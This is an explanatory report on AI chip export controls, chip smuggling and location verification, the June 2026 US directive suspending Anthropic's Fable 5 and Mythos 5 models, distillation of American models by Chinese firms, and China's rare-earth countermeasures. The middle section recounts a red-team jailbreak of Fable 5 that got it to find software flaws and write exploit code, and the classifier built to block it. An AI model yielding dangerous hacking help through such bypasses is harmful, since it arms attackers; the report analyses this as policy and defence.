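Two unnamed people who know a former Megaspeed executive told The Information, a technology news site, that she had helped arrange the shipment of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be nearly five times the number missing from Nvidia's first audit, though some of the chips may be the same ones.

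Criminal cases provide firmer evidence about methods, although most have yet to reach a verdict.

| Case | What prosecutors allege | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu, Texas | Exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s | Pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Two Chinese nationals, California | Shipped chips through Singapore and Malaysia from 2022 to 2025 | Charged, August 2025 |
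| Super Micro co-founder and two others | Smuggled AI servers to China and staged dummies for inspectors | Charged, March 2026 |
| Owner of Earthmade Computer, California | Sent over $300 million of servers to China with false end-user papers | Arrested, October 2026 |
| Chief executive of Aperia, Singapore | Ran a smuggling operation | Pleaded not guilty |

In the Super Micro case, a Bangkok company reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald calculates that the servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. A seller could have made the same comparison before shipping.

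*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) notes that investigators in the two California cases reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips had left. Courts can punish smugglers who plead guilty, but this doesn't recover the chips.

### Tracking a chip after the sale

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a signal quickly. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its built-in secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes.

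Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 500 kilometres, so it can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. A reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds by fibre. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be in Shanghai or it may be nearby on a congested network.

That makes the cut-off hard to set. If the landmark rejects every reply slower than 5 milliseconds, it will flag many honest owners with slow connections. If it accepts replies of up to 40 milliseconds, a smuggler in Shanghai with a fast private line could pass. In computer simulations by Rajaraman and colleagues, replies over ordinary 5G varied by about 39 milliseconds, enough to hide nearly 4,000 kilometres of cable. Their design, which puts a radio inside the chip's packaging, cut the variation to 2.6 milliseconds and detected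 every attempt to relay the signal over 300 kilometres. Nobody has built it, and it could not help with chips already sold.

The ordinary version is cheap by comparison. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Engineers have tested a basic prototype on H100s. But the method can't locate a chip while smugglers are moving it in a crate, and an attacker who takes over a landmark can fake the timing. It also can't show who is using a chip, so a server in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents would pass every test. To catch that, auditors would have to check how much computing power a data centre provides to each customer.

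Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, was optional at first, but at the end of November the company announced that specialist cloud providers outside the United States would have to use it (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Operators can switch the software off because it runs on their own machines, but a customer that stops reporting gives Nvidia a reason to visit.

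An in-person inspection can establish that particular working chips were in the building that day. It provides the strongest evidence available, but it is also the most expensive method and can still fail. According to the Super Micro indictment, the defendants filled racks with non-working replicas, put real serial-number stickers on them, and had one defendant pose as an assistant from the local law firm. Inspectors should therefore switch machines on as well as read labels. Live video inspection costs less, but an operator could substitute AI-generated footage, so the inspector has to make unexpected requests, such as asking staff to open a particular rack.

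Avellar and Grunewald also suggest inspecting randomly chosen chips. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship each one to a nearby American embassy or trade office, which would check it and return it. The short deadline would make it hard to fetch a chip from China in time.

All of these checks work better with a registry, a list of every chip's serial number, owner and location. Without one, an inspector doesn't know which chips should be in the building and can't choose a fair sample. A registry can't prove that a chip is where its owner claims, however. Resales abroad would be its weak point, because the registry would depend on foreign resellers to report them.

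### How many chips an inspector has to check

An inspector can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose 1 per cent of a large shipment is missing and the inspector asks to see 300 chips chosen at random from the registry. The chance that all 300 are present is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing. A sample of 300 works about as well for a million chips as for 50,000.

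| Share of chips missing | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In Megaspeed's case, Nvidia at first failed to find 37 per cent of the chips. Looking for seven chips chosen at random would have had about a 96 per cent chance of showing that at least one was missing. A small sample is therefore enough to detect a gap that large, but it is difficult to get an honest list of the chips, access to the building and a reliable test.

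Convincing replicas greatly increase the number of checks an inspector needs. If replicas fool the inspector nine times in ten, finding a 1 per cent gap takes about 3,000 checks, as many as a 0.1 per cent gap would take without replicas.

Honest owners can also fail a random check. In a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of the chips each year because of faults. If nobody had updated the registry for a year, a random check of 300 chips at a similar centre would find at least one missing about 74 per cent of the time, even with no smuggling. Inspectors should therefore ask the owner about a missing chip, and allege smuggling only if they find a pattern of missing chips.

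BIS has too few people to do much of this itself. The administration has asked for $450 million for the agency in 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still not be enough. They propose a system of accredited private auditors, which doesn't yet exist.

### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring chip tracking. Its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

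- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment.

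A senior House Republican released the full text of the defense bill, more than 4,000 pages, on 8 December, and the House could vote within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The Senate and the president would still have to approve it. Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act. An earlier draft banned companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, from servicing restricted machines in China, but the new version would let them do so with American permission.

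The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

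The version that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose signal checks, inspections or another method, and give it up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which an operator can prepare for, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The sampling example supports this, because its 95 per cent figure applies only if the operator can't guess which chips the inspector will ask for.

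### What China has to work with

Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of recently added AI compute is in the United States and 10 per cent is in China, but its figures leave out what Chinese companies rent abroad and probably miss some smuggled chips. If Grunewald is right that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of what China uses, and Epoch AI missed all of them, the Chinese share would be nearly 20 per cent. The true figure is probably between 10 and 20 per cent, and the United States would still have at least three times as much compute as China.

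Chinese factories can't yet make enough chips to replace those the controls block. Somala and Bye's forecast of Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent in computing power to roughly 210,000 Nvidia B300s. If SemiAnalysis is right that China already has 1.5 gigawatts of smuggled chips, those provide about two to four times as much computing power as that forecast, depending on how many are Blackwells. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, makes advanced chips with older equipment, which takes more steps and tends to spoil more of them. Controls on high-bandwidth memory also limit Huawei's output. China has plenty of electricity to run large clusters of weaker chips, but Huawei still has to make enough of them.

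Licensed sales have added little, although the January 2026 rule allowed many more. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have reached mainland China since December 2025. In computing power, that is well under a tenth of Huawei's planned output for the year. Beijing had discouraged companies from buying them, and by early December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Faisal. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

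Chinese developers complain of shortages. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. These developers would benefit from looser rules, and scarcity makes their results look more impressive. But the shortage is probably real, because companies that had enough chips would be unlikely to pay smugglers' prices for more.

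Despite the shortage, Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about three months on Raschka's general index. The Commerce Department estimates a lag of eight months for one DeepSeek model. Compute alone would suggest a longer lag. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models doubles about every six months. At that pace, a country with a seventh of the compute would be about 17 months behind, and one with just over a quarter about 11 months. This comparison is rough because it assumes that each country's leading developer gets the same share of the national total.

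Something other than compute must be closing the rest of the gap. Chinese developers have found ways to train models more efficiently, and they can read published American research. They also use distillation, which could undercut the chip controls, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026).

### Do the controls work?

Supporters of the controls argue that they slow China by limiting its compute. If so, Chinese developers should be short of chips, go to great lengths to get foreign ones, release models later and serve fewer users. The first two are clearly true. The evidence on release dates is mixed. Chinese models' lag behind American ones has fluctuated since 2024 but has not grown overall, even as the American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Supporters can reply that without the controls there might be no lag at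 all.

Opponents of the controls argue that they push China to build its own chip industry and cost American companies money they would have spent on research. If so, Chinese chips should take a growing share of their home market, American sales should fall and, eventually, Chinese chips should become good enough to export. Chinese designers already supply more than half of their home market. Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the year to January 2025, well above its current rate, and wrote off $4.5 billion when Washington blocked the H20 chip that spring. But its total sales have risen several times over since 2022 because other customers bought nearly everything it could make, so the lost Chinese sales are unlikely to have left it short of money for research. That could change if demand elsewhere weakens.

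A large share of the Chinese market also means less when chips are scarce. If Nvidia can't sell in China, Chinese designers will gain share even if their output barely grows. Total output is a better test, and by Somala and Bye's figures Nvidia's is still about 25 times Huawei's. Huawei would take about eight years to catch up if its output grew by half each year relative to Nvidia's, or less than five if it doubled.

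Both accounts can be right, because they mostly concern different periods. Controls could delay Chinese developers by several months now and leave the United States facing a stronger competitor in the 2030s. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the next few years matter. People who expect AI to transform military power by 2030 will accept a stronger Huawei later, while people who expect slow change will care more about who supplies the world's chips in 2035. Controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to ease this trade-off by also holding back Chinese chip factories, which is why supporters care so much about the MATCH Act.

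Patel and colleagues defend a middle position, that Chinese companies should be able to rent American chips but not own them. They argue that American companies would keep the profits, the United States could monitor Chinese developers and cut them off almost immediately, and China would have slightly less reason to use its own chips. The argument is strongest against the policy of early 2026, which eased sales of H200s, because chips can't be taken back once they are sold. It is weaker on monitoring, since a company renting out a chip may see how busy it is without knowing what model it is training. The threat of being cut off also gives Chinese companies a reason to prepare for losing access.

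No one can settle the argument by measurement, because no one can observe what would have happened in China without the controls. Comparing the years before and after October 2022 doesn't help much, since ChatGPT appeared the next month and set off a worldwide rush for chips. There is also no similar country without the controls to compare China with. China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years before 2022, so some of Huawei's growth would have happened anyway.

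The controls have also never applied in full. DeepSeek trained V3, the base for R1, on H800s, which Nvidia could sell legally until October 2023. DeepSeek's success showed that the first version of the rules was weak. Neither that success nor the models that Chinese companies trained on rented or smuggled Blackwells can show what strict controls would have done.

The rule on rented chips may provide better evidence, because it cuts off a large supply fairly suddenly. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and Nanos and colleagues describe data-centre operators with Chinese tenants trying to sell their chips. If a lack of compute is holding Chinese developers back, their releases should slow during 2027, as Moonshot predicts. If releases don't slow, either compute matters less than supporters of the controls believe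 or the chips are still getting through. Distinguishing between those explanations would require the kind of tracking that Congress is now debating.

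## Controls on AI models and on access to them

Chip controls limit who can build a strong AI model, but a rival may not need to build one. It can steal the weights of an American model, use the model over the internet, or collect the model's answers and train its own model on them. A government that wants to keep a model from a rival has to guard against all three.

### Weights, use and answers

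Once someone steals a model's weights or the developer publishes them, anyone with a copy can keep the model for good. Weights are still the easiest of the three to fit into export law, which deals mainly with things that move from one country to another. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the "cleanest fit" because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights doesn't reach ordinary customers, who use the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. It mostly affects foreign data centres and the developer's own foreign staff.

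Developers can easily cut off access to a running model, but policing its use is hard. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the Washington think tank R Street, points out that people can sign up with little more than an email address, disguise their location with a virtual private network, and forward the answers to anyone. A developer who notices can close the account, but can't take back the answers the user has already received. Those answers can be used to train another model, a practice called distillation, even if the developer forbids it.

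### The weight control of 2025

BIS first tried to control the export of model weights in January 2025, as part of its framework on the worldwide spread of AI chips. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. An H200 running at 40 per cent of its top 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so 100,000 of them would take about a month to reach that threshold. By the same arithmetic, training DeepSeek's V3 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the threshold.

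Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could move controlled weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. Outside those allied countries, they also had to store the weights securely. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) extended the control to weights produced abroad on controlled chips, including the weights of models that had been trained further. A cloud company that helped certain foreign customers train such a model had to ask those customers whether they planned to export it.

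BIS exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. Under the second exemption, control of a closed model would have ended once an open one caught up. Raschka's figures suggest this would have taken only about three months if officials had judged power by performance. The threshold also measured how much computing went into a model rather than what the model could do, and developers can use distillation to get more ability from less computing.

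The control never took effect in practice because the Trump administration chose not to enforce the framework. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the framework and, as Morrison Foerster confirms, removed the entry for model weights from the control list.

### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cyber security. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had rejected a stronger draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The earlier plan had a 90-day review period, R Street reports.

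The final order, the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

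A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected cyber defenders. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

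At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even inside the United States or as an Anthropic employee. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would have to disable both models for everyone. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so Americans also lost access, although the order didn't cover them.

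On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, from the controls on Mythos 5 only. For several days, some American organisations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody could use Fable 5, the safer one. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

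### What worried the government

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that Amazon's findings made the White House worry about China's access to the model. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two rival explanations. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission, and the other is that the order was part of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

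Rozenshtein summarises the fullest defence of the order, which came from Sacks. Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that officials used export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed nothing dangerous. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in these results, because the report had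 embarrassed it. But if the results are right, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 did nothing to keep this particular ability from China.

A better argument for the government's concern is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, so only the safeguards keep the public from using skills that Anthropic considered too dangerous to offer openly. A small flaw in those safeguards may be a sign of a larger one. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills, although testers had spent thousands of hours without finding one. This argument would justify asking for a fix or more testing, but it doesn't explain why the restriction depended on nationality, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak.

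Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also wrongly blocks more requests during ordinary programming. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would consider how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion.

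### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS require a single company to get a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Before this, it had never used one to restrict every foreign person in the world.

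Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal powers the letter relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. This second power seems unlikely to cover a programmer in Canada.

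Both powers apply only if there is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as one. Showing a foreign colleague a model's weights is probably such a release, but a customer who queries the model receives only text.

The government could argue that some of this text is itself controlled. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein suggests this arguably covers answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. The government could also argue that access amounts to a release because a foreign company can use distillation to copy much of what the model can do.

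Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds these arguments strained because users never see the weights, the design or the source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation similarly takes laborious work to recover something the user never received. The letter also restricted the models as a whole, without identifying any dangerous kind of answer.

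BIS has advised in the past that remote use of cloud services is generally not an export, and companies still relied on that advice in June, which also counts against the order. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests members thought it had none. This is weaker evidence, because Congress sometimes writes into law a power that an agency already claims. Overall, the government has a plausible case for controlling certain dangerous answers but a poor one for controlling all use of a model.

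No court has decided whether a customer's use of a model in the cloud counts as an export. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that the company argued that no existing export category covered a model in the cloud and that the law protects the free flow of "informational materials". The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The November rule on rented computing power largely avoids this question because it requires a licence for supplying the chips to a data centre and doesn't depend on treating each customer's use as an export.

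### Does denying a model improve security?

Even a lawful ban can make a country less safe, because defenders use the same models as attackers. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, suppose each side finds any given flaw with probability 0.9 if it has the best model and 0.5 if it doesn't. The table shows how many flaws attackers could still use if defenders repair everything they find, and how many if they repair only 12 per cent, the share that open-source maintainers had repaired by November.

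| Who has the best model | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 9 | 80 |
| Neither side | 25 | 47 |
| Attackers only | 45 | 85 |

Taking the model from both attackers and defenders helps if defenders are slow to repair flaws and does harm if they are quick. Taking it only from defenders does harm in both cases. The June shutdown applied to everyone, but a lasting ban on foreign users would probably be closer to the last row, because a bank in Frankfurt would obey it while a foreign intelligence service could try to use an American's account.

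The order also affected some of the people best placed to fix the safeguards, and losing even a few specialists for two weeks could delay a repair. But citizens and permanent residents born abroad don't count as foreign persons, so Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) overstate the problem in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. They argue that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, since up to 70 per cent of technical staff are foreign-born.

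Open-weight models limit how long a ban can work. In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests. Even a perfect and permanent ban on foreign use of Mythos 5 would therefore have kept that level of skill from other countries for only about four months. That delay could be valuable if defenders used it to repair critical software, but less so if the ban also kept many of those defenders from using the model. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 on 13 June is a poorer guide to a ban's limits, because GLM-5.2 was weaker than the models Anthropic had withdrawn. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe that release as the market's reply to the order, but Z.ai must have trained the model long before, so at most the timing and the marketing could have been a reply.

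### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried to keep powerful software from foreigners before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could usually export only weakened versions with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to find such a key in three and a half hours.

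Stronger encryption software spread abroad despite the controls. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP reached other countries soon after its release in 1991, and federal investigators pursued him for about three years before dropping the case. His supporters printed the source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into computers. The government removed most of the restrictions in 2000, but many programs kept the weak versions for compatibility. The controls were still making Americans less secure 15 years after most of them ended, because researchers found in 2015 that attackers could trick many websites into using the weak versions.

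The comparison fits open-weight models well, because anyone who has downloaded one can pass it on, as people did with PGP. It fits closed models less well, because very few companies can train a frontier model, whereas good programmers anywhere could write strong encryption from published mathematics. A developer can also switch off a closed model that runs on its own servers. Encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that finds software flaws is useful for both attack and defence. Withholding such a model for a few months is therefore more feasible than withholding encryption was, and more likely to stop some attacks.

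### Learning from a rival's answers

A company that wants to distil a stronger model sends it a large set of prompts, such as programming problems. The company removes the bad answers (it can test code by running it) and trains its own model to imitate the rest. The new model learns ways of solving problems that the original developer may have spent a great deal to find. The company doesn't get the original weights, and it still has to pre-train its own model.

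Ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each from Fable 5 would cost only about $1 million at its listed price of $50 per million tokens. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Zero data retention makes such campaigns harder to detect.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

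People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. One American official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have a stake in the answer, because if distillation is the main cause, Chinese engineers deserve less credit and the chip controls look less like a failure.

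A small set of well-chosen answers can matter a great deal in post-training, so the amount of text involved doesn't settle the dispute. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, the 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro provides some evidence that distillation isn't the whole explanation. It matched Mythos 5 at hacking within about four months. Moonshot would have struggled to copy that skill directly, because Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners and had trained Fable 5's classifiers to block hacking requests. But Moonshot could have copied general programming ability from Fable 5, and hacking skill tends to improve with that. A better test would be whether the Chinese lag grows after American developers block most of the suspect accounts.

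### Government review before release

Trump's June order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary review. Review before release was still voluntary at the federal level in early December 2026, but developers now have more reason to take part because they have seen what Commerce can do to a model after release. At the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners on 26 June, the day Lutnick sent his second letter. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to let them test the safeguards. R Street calls the June letter the kind of mandatory approval that the executive order ruled out.

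Since July, the main federal measures have been the White House Accord of September and the November rule on chips. Other governments' laws go further. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that China requires a security assessment and registration before any public release, and that more than 700 models had completed registration by the end of 2025. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess risks, test their models against attack and report serious incidents. Regulators there have had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

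Anthropic does not object in principle to government power over releases. In an essay published days before the June letter, Dario Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors find its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Congress has not done so, and Commerce could try the same approach with another developer because no court ruled on the June letter.

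## How China and US allies respond to the controls

World trade often passes through a few hubs that are hard to avoid. Banks send most international payment instructions through one messaging system, SWIFT, and a single Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the best AI chips. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that a government with jurisdiction over such a hub can use it to cut rivals off (the chokepoint effect) or to watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect). The government also needs laws that let it give orders to the companies involved. In 2019 the United States could monitor much of the world's internet traffic but had no legal means of making its online companies cut other countries off. Its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models used export law to do roughly that for AI.

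A hub gives a government this power only if buyers can't go elsewhere. Oil is hard to use as a weapon because so many countries sell it. Edward Fishman, a former US sanctions official, argues that a chokepoint takes a near monopoly. His examples include Nvidia, with more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips, and China, which refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. (Nvidia's share of all AI compute is lower, because Google and Amazon also design chips for their own use.)

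When a country uses its control of economic hubs against others, it gives them a reason to protect themselves, as in the security dilemma. In 2018 Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from its American suppliers. Farrell and Newman report that this apparently led Beijing to rethink its reliance on foreign chips. They expect faster change if American allies also feel threatened, because rich allies control hubs of their own or could afford to build new ones.

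### China's controls on rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in the strong magnets in car motors, wind turbines and missiles. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. That October, ten days after BIS extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, China announced controls on five more and on some foreign-made goods.

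*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (MOFCOM, 2025) would have required companies outside China, from December, to get a Chinese permit to export certain magnets, parts and chipmaking materials if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value. A $1,000 part with $1 of Chinese terbium in its magnet would have needed a permit. The ministry would normally have refused permits for military use, and decided case by case on exports for making advanced chips or for research on AI with potential military uses. Mayer Brown (2025) compares the rule to American controls on foreign-made products, but notes that it covered a wide range of commercial goods whether or not they were relevant to national security.

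According to *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (Baskaran, 2025), the controls threatened American arms makers and chip suppliers and gave China more leverage before a meeting between the two presidents. The controls seem to have worked, since Washington suspended its affiliates rule for a year after the meeting. China also suspended the October controls, so the part on foreign-made goods never took effect.

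On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It has also suspended, until 27 January, a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and arms makers use these metals, and China still bars sales to American military users (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

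China never suspended its April 2025 licensing requirements (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026), and trade has not recovered. Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026), a summary of a think tank's analysis, puts US rare-earth imports nearly 75 per cent below their level before the restrictions. China's total magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao (2026) in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, so there is no general shortage of magnets.

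Japan has had similar trouble since January 2026, when China restricted sales to it during a dispute over Taiwan. Japan's imports of dysprosium, which helps magnets work at high temperatures, fell by 82 per cent to 13 tonnes in the first half of the year (Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026)). China's August shipments of finished magnets to Japan were down only 17 per cent on a year earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). China may be deliberately withholding the materials others need to make magnets while continuing to sell them its own.

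Some of China's other measures fit that reading. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on ten American companies and organisations, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build a supply chain outside China. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* describes this as retaliation for a longer US list of companies linked to the Chinese military. A month later China cut off 14 European companies and institutes, including the arms maker Rheinmetall, the day after the EU sanctioned 14 mainland Chinese and Hong Kong companies over Russia.

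The Economist's *Xi Jinping’s weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* predicts that China's power over rare-earth supplies will weaken each time China uses it. BMW and Renault, it notes, already sell electric cars with no rare earths in their motors. Japan's experience suggests that moving away from Chinese supplies takes a long time. China restricted Japan's supply in 2010, and Japan has been looking for other sources ever since.

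### Buying fewer American chips

China has also limited its own purchases of American chips. In July 2025, soon after Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, the Chinese internet regulator questioned the company about claims that the chip could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the claims. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China. By November Beijing had reportedly barred foreign AI chips from new data centres built with state money, and in 2026 it discouraged purchases of the H200. The chip-tracking bills now before Congress will probably deepen Chinese suspicion of American chips.

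These limits deprive Nvidia of sales and give Washington less leverage from permitting exports. But because Nvidia has plenty of other customers, much of the harm has probably fallen on Chinese developers. China benefits because its chip designers get more customers and its developers have to adapt their software to domestic chips, which makes it easier to buy more of those chips later.

The Chinese government also supports domestic chipmakers directly, so that American controls will eventually matter less. It set up its main chip fund in 2014, well before the AI controls, and the third round in 2024 raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Some local governments reportedly subsidise electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips. Chinese output is still far below Nvidia's.

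### Keeping Chinese AI at home

In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its roughly $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, after the deal had closed. The order gave other Chinese founders reason to doubt that they could sell to an American company. That summer the commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to Hogue-Spears in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*.

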